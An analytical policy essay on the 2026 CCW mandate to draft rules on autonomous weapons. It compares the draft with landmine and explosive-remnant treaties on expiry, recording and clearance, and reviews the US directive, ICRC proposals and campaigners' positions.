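The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference reached agreement a day after its scheduled end on 20 November 2026. Experts now have two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments left the text's legal form open.

The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia, which also resisted binding rules, had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, and Britain asked for one with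 broad support.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties. Under the consensus rule, one determined objector can block a decision that a majority supports. The outcome is much faster than the American proposal, but it doesn't give Austria and its allies the commitment they wanted.

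Binding rules on autonomous weapons could take years to enter into force after adoption. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states accept it. Amended Protocol II, on mines, took two years and seven months from adoption to entry into force, and Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, took about three years.

- Experts finish the text and states adopt it: late 2028.
- The protocol takes effect, at the pace of the earlier two: between mid-2031 and late 2031.
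- If states may delay the technical rules for nine years, as in 1996: 2040.

At its present rate, TAF Industries would build about 1.9 million drones during the two years of drafting alone. Most will have stopped working or been destroyed long before any protocol applies, but the rules would still matter for later weapons that can stay active much longer.

### The draft compared with mine law

The table compares the December 2025 draft with the three treaties on mines and explosive remnants.

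| | Amended Protocol II | Protocol V | Mine Ban Treaty | GGE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | For scatterable antipersonnel mines: at most 10% left after 30 days, and 1 in 1,000 live after 120 | None | Zero, because it bans every antipersonnel mine | None |
| Backup device | Required for the same mines | None | Not needed | Optional |
| Recording | Position, type, number and date, or area and self-destruct time | Types, amounts and places, as far as practicable | Location of known and suspected mines | None |
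| Marking | Fences, signs and guards around long-lived antipersonnel mines | Where feasible | Until clearance is complete | None |
| Clearance | Whoever controls the ground, without delay | Whoever controls the ground, as soon as feasible | Whoever controls the ground, within ten years plus extensions | None |
| Responsibility after hostilities | The user stays responsible and owes help if it has lost the ground | The user owes help where feasible | Members able to help should do so | Accountability for "decisions", but no duty towards what remains |
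| Reporting | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Internal reporting of incidents |

Without a numerical time limit, an inspector has nothing to check a weapon's timer against. Suppose one army fits 1,000 weapons with 30-day timers and another fits 1,000 with five-year timers, and all the timers work. The first army's weapons could stay dangerous for a combined 82 years (1,000 × 30 ÷ 365), and the second army's for 5,000. The second army could still call its timers timely if it expected to defend a border for decades.

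The draft's tests might not catch a faulty timer either. According to the ICRC, the July version required the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately reliable, but shutdown is not one of those functions. The draft also required more broadly that the weapon's "operation and functioning" be predictable and reliable. A careful state could read that as covering shutdown, but a state that wanted to save money on testing could decide it didn't.

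Without a duty to record where these weapons are lost, clearance would be expensive. A drone lost on a 40 km flight might lie anywhere within 8 km², and searching that area would cost about $6 million at the average clearance cost in Laos. A visual search would cost much less if the drone lay on the surface, but clearance teams could avoid most of the search if the crew had saved the drone's last position. The July draft did require autonomous weapons to be traceable, which would help investigators work out why a weapon attacked. The logs kept for this could also show clearance teams where the weapon came down, but nothing obliges an army to share them.

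The draft's idea of a perimeter is also weaker than marking, because the people inside cannot see it.

Many states don't file the yearly reports that mine law requires, but even an incomplete set of reports showed that Angola needed twice the time it had requested to clear its mines. Without reports, outsiders would have to learn about expired or lost weapons from accidents.

The governments that drafted the text can fairly answer much of this criticism. The text is a set of elements and can't be judged as a finished treaty, and a new CCW protocol needn't repeat what the existing ones contain. Protocol V already applies to an unexploded warhead, whether a pilot or software guided it, and both Russia and Ukraine are parties. Its duties to record and clear therefore cover a drone that crashed during an attack, though they are weakly worded. They are harder to apply to a weapon that never attacked.

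### A drone that fits no category

A drone that lands beside a road to wait for a target has an unclear legal status. Protocol V covers unexploded ordnance, meaning munitions that someone used and that "should have exploded" but did not, and abandoned ordnance, which a party left behind without using. If the drone's battery dies before a target arrives, it may fit neither category. Its crew arguably used it by flying it there, so it isn't abandoned in the treaty's sense, but it also hasn't failed to explode, because nothing triggered it. Most governments would sensibly treat it as a remnant, but one that wanted to avoid paying for clearance could exploit the gap.

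A drone that is still live and picks its own targets might count as a mine. Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground or another surface and designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. The drone lies on the ground and reacts to a vehicle, though it takes off before exploding. People call the American M93 Hornet a mine even though it launches a munition at its target.

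The answer would determine how strict the rules on expiry are:

- If the drone is a scatterable anti-vehicle mine, it needs a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism with a backup, but only "to the extent feasible".
- If it is a scatterable antipersonnel mine, the limits of 30 and 120 days apply, and members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not have it at all.
- If it is only an autonomous weapon, the draft asks that someone be able to deactivate it in a timely manner.

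An army would clearly prefer the last label. It could also change a weapon's category with a software update that adds people to a target list previously limited to trucks. The simplest remedy would be a sentence in the new text applying the strictest relevant limit to any munition that waits for its target, regardless of its other legal classifications.

### The American directive

The United States has had its own directive on autonomy in weapon systems since 2012. It limits the time and area of an engagement and requires weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2024). If how a system operates changes, for instance through machine learning, the Pentagon has to test it again.

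As of March 2026, the January 2023 revision was still the latest, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon's definitions were debated again that summer. Going by its title, the July article in Just Security supported an update and opposed an overhaul.

The directive has a stricter rule on stopping than the GGE draft. Under the directive, a weapon that can't keep within its limits has to end the engagement or refer back to a person, whereas the draft only calls for somebody to be able to deactivate it. The directive also addresses software updates better than the draft, because it requires retesting after a change.

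But the directive ties the time limit to what the commander intends. If a commander intends to block a mountain pass for ten years, a weapon that stays armed for ten years complies. The rule is also written for engagements, so it is unclear how it applies to a weapon that has waited for months without engaging anything. The directive does little after the fighting ends, because it does not require anyone to clear leftover weapons and it excludes mines and unexploded ordnance.

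The directive is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can change it by itself, as it did with its 1% standard for cluster munitions. It has held up better than American landmine policy, lasting through three changes of president, but its limits have not yet kept American forces from a weapon they badly needed.

### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC wants binding rules that ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has asked for limits on the duration, area and scale of their use, and for supervision that lets someone intervene and deactivate them in time.

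The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the July draft. One would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording is almost the same as in the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine. The ban would cover a waiting drone that attacks people, whether or not the drone is legally a mine.

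The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are military targets only because of how soldiers are using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes, and so is a civilian object again when it is hit.

The ICRC makes this argument about attacks during a war, but it applies even more strongly afterwards. After a war, motorcycles and trucks return to civilian use, while tanks remain military vehicles. A forgotten weapon that attacked only tanks would have few targets left, as long as its software didn't mistake tractors for tanks. The restriction would also forbid weapons that treat every motorcycle near the front as a target. Commanders in Ukraine would resist that, since soldiers on motorcycles are among their main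 targets.

Neither addition concerns clearance, records or failure rates. The ICRC probably had tactical reasons for keeping the list short. It wanted states to preserve the existing draft and start negotiating in 2027, and every new demand would give opponents something to object to. During the Review Conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control. On 3 December, after the mandate had left the question open, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called for a fresh look at a specific ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons.

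### Is mine law the right model?

Lewis's proposal to model rules for autonomous weapons on Amended Protocol II has merit because the protocol binds military powers that refused to join the Mine Ban Treaty. It also shows that governments can agree on numerical standards for expiry, which the GGE draft lacks.

The compliance record supports this model only moderately, because outsiders know little about whether the parties follow the protocol, and American mines performed far worse in Kuwait than in tests. Armies in Ukraine have also been removing the radio links needed for the remote deactivation Lewis hoped for, so the case for regulation now has to rely on automatic expiry instead.

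In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2020) doubted that campaigners against autonomous weapons should copy the campaign against landmines. Autonomy is a function that manufacturers can add to many weapons, not a particular kind of object like a mine. Autonomous weapons were also hard to picture, whereas mines had thousands of visible victims. Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to rely more on human dignity and human control, because the argument that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers might weaken as the technology improved.

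Their point about objects fits the record well. An inspector can count the mines in a depot, but a drone looks the same with or without software that picks targets, and its owner could remove the software before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. The paragraph on stockpiles that the chair deleted in September would therefore have been much harder to police than the rule it was modelled on.

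Their point about victims has held up less well. By July 2026 software had chosen the target in an attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, so campaigners can now name the place and date of such an attack.

The difference between objects and functions favours copying mine law on expiry, because a timer, a separate battery and a circuit that cuts power to the fuze are physical parts. An inspector can find them in a warhead, much as one can count the submunitions in a shell to check the exemptions in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Even if Rosert and Sauer are right that the landmine campaign is a poor template for banning autonomy, states could still borrow the landmine rules on shutdown.

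Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want a binding treaty. Days before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed. In September, Human Rights Watch had asked delegates to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and to leave a ban on systems that target people for the negotiations.

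States that join bans have mostly stopped using the weapons, but most recent users of mines and cluster munitions never joined, and five members left the Mine Ban Treaty when the danger from Russia grew. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, Ukraine and the United States would leave out the armies that are developing these weapons fastest. A treaty that included all three would need their consent to every provision. Campaigners can answer that the landmine ban seems to have influenced the United States even though it never joined.

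Binding rules would also be weakest at preventing harm from leftover weapons. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have kept their promise to clear mines less well than their other promises, and Docherty's statement included no call for a clearance duty. The campaign has understandably concentrated on who decides to kill, but even the strictest rule on human control would not remove an expired drone from a field.

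Several governments hold that existing law is enough. Russia says international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. Türkiye accepts guidance but not new standards. The argument has strengths. The ban on indiscriminate attacks binds every army, including those that would never sign a new treaty, and specific rules have not restrained everyone. Russia has accepted Amended Protocol II and Protocol V, yet it has mined large parts of Ukraine.

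Still, the mine record counts against relying on general law for expiry. The duties to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to take precautions apply to a decision to attack. A commander can meet them when laying a minefield, and the mines can still kill a child thirty years later, when nobody is deciding to attack. Where no specific treaty duty applied, as with Israel's strike data for Lebanon and Armenia's maps of Agdam, the information that would have saved lives came late or only in exchange for something.
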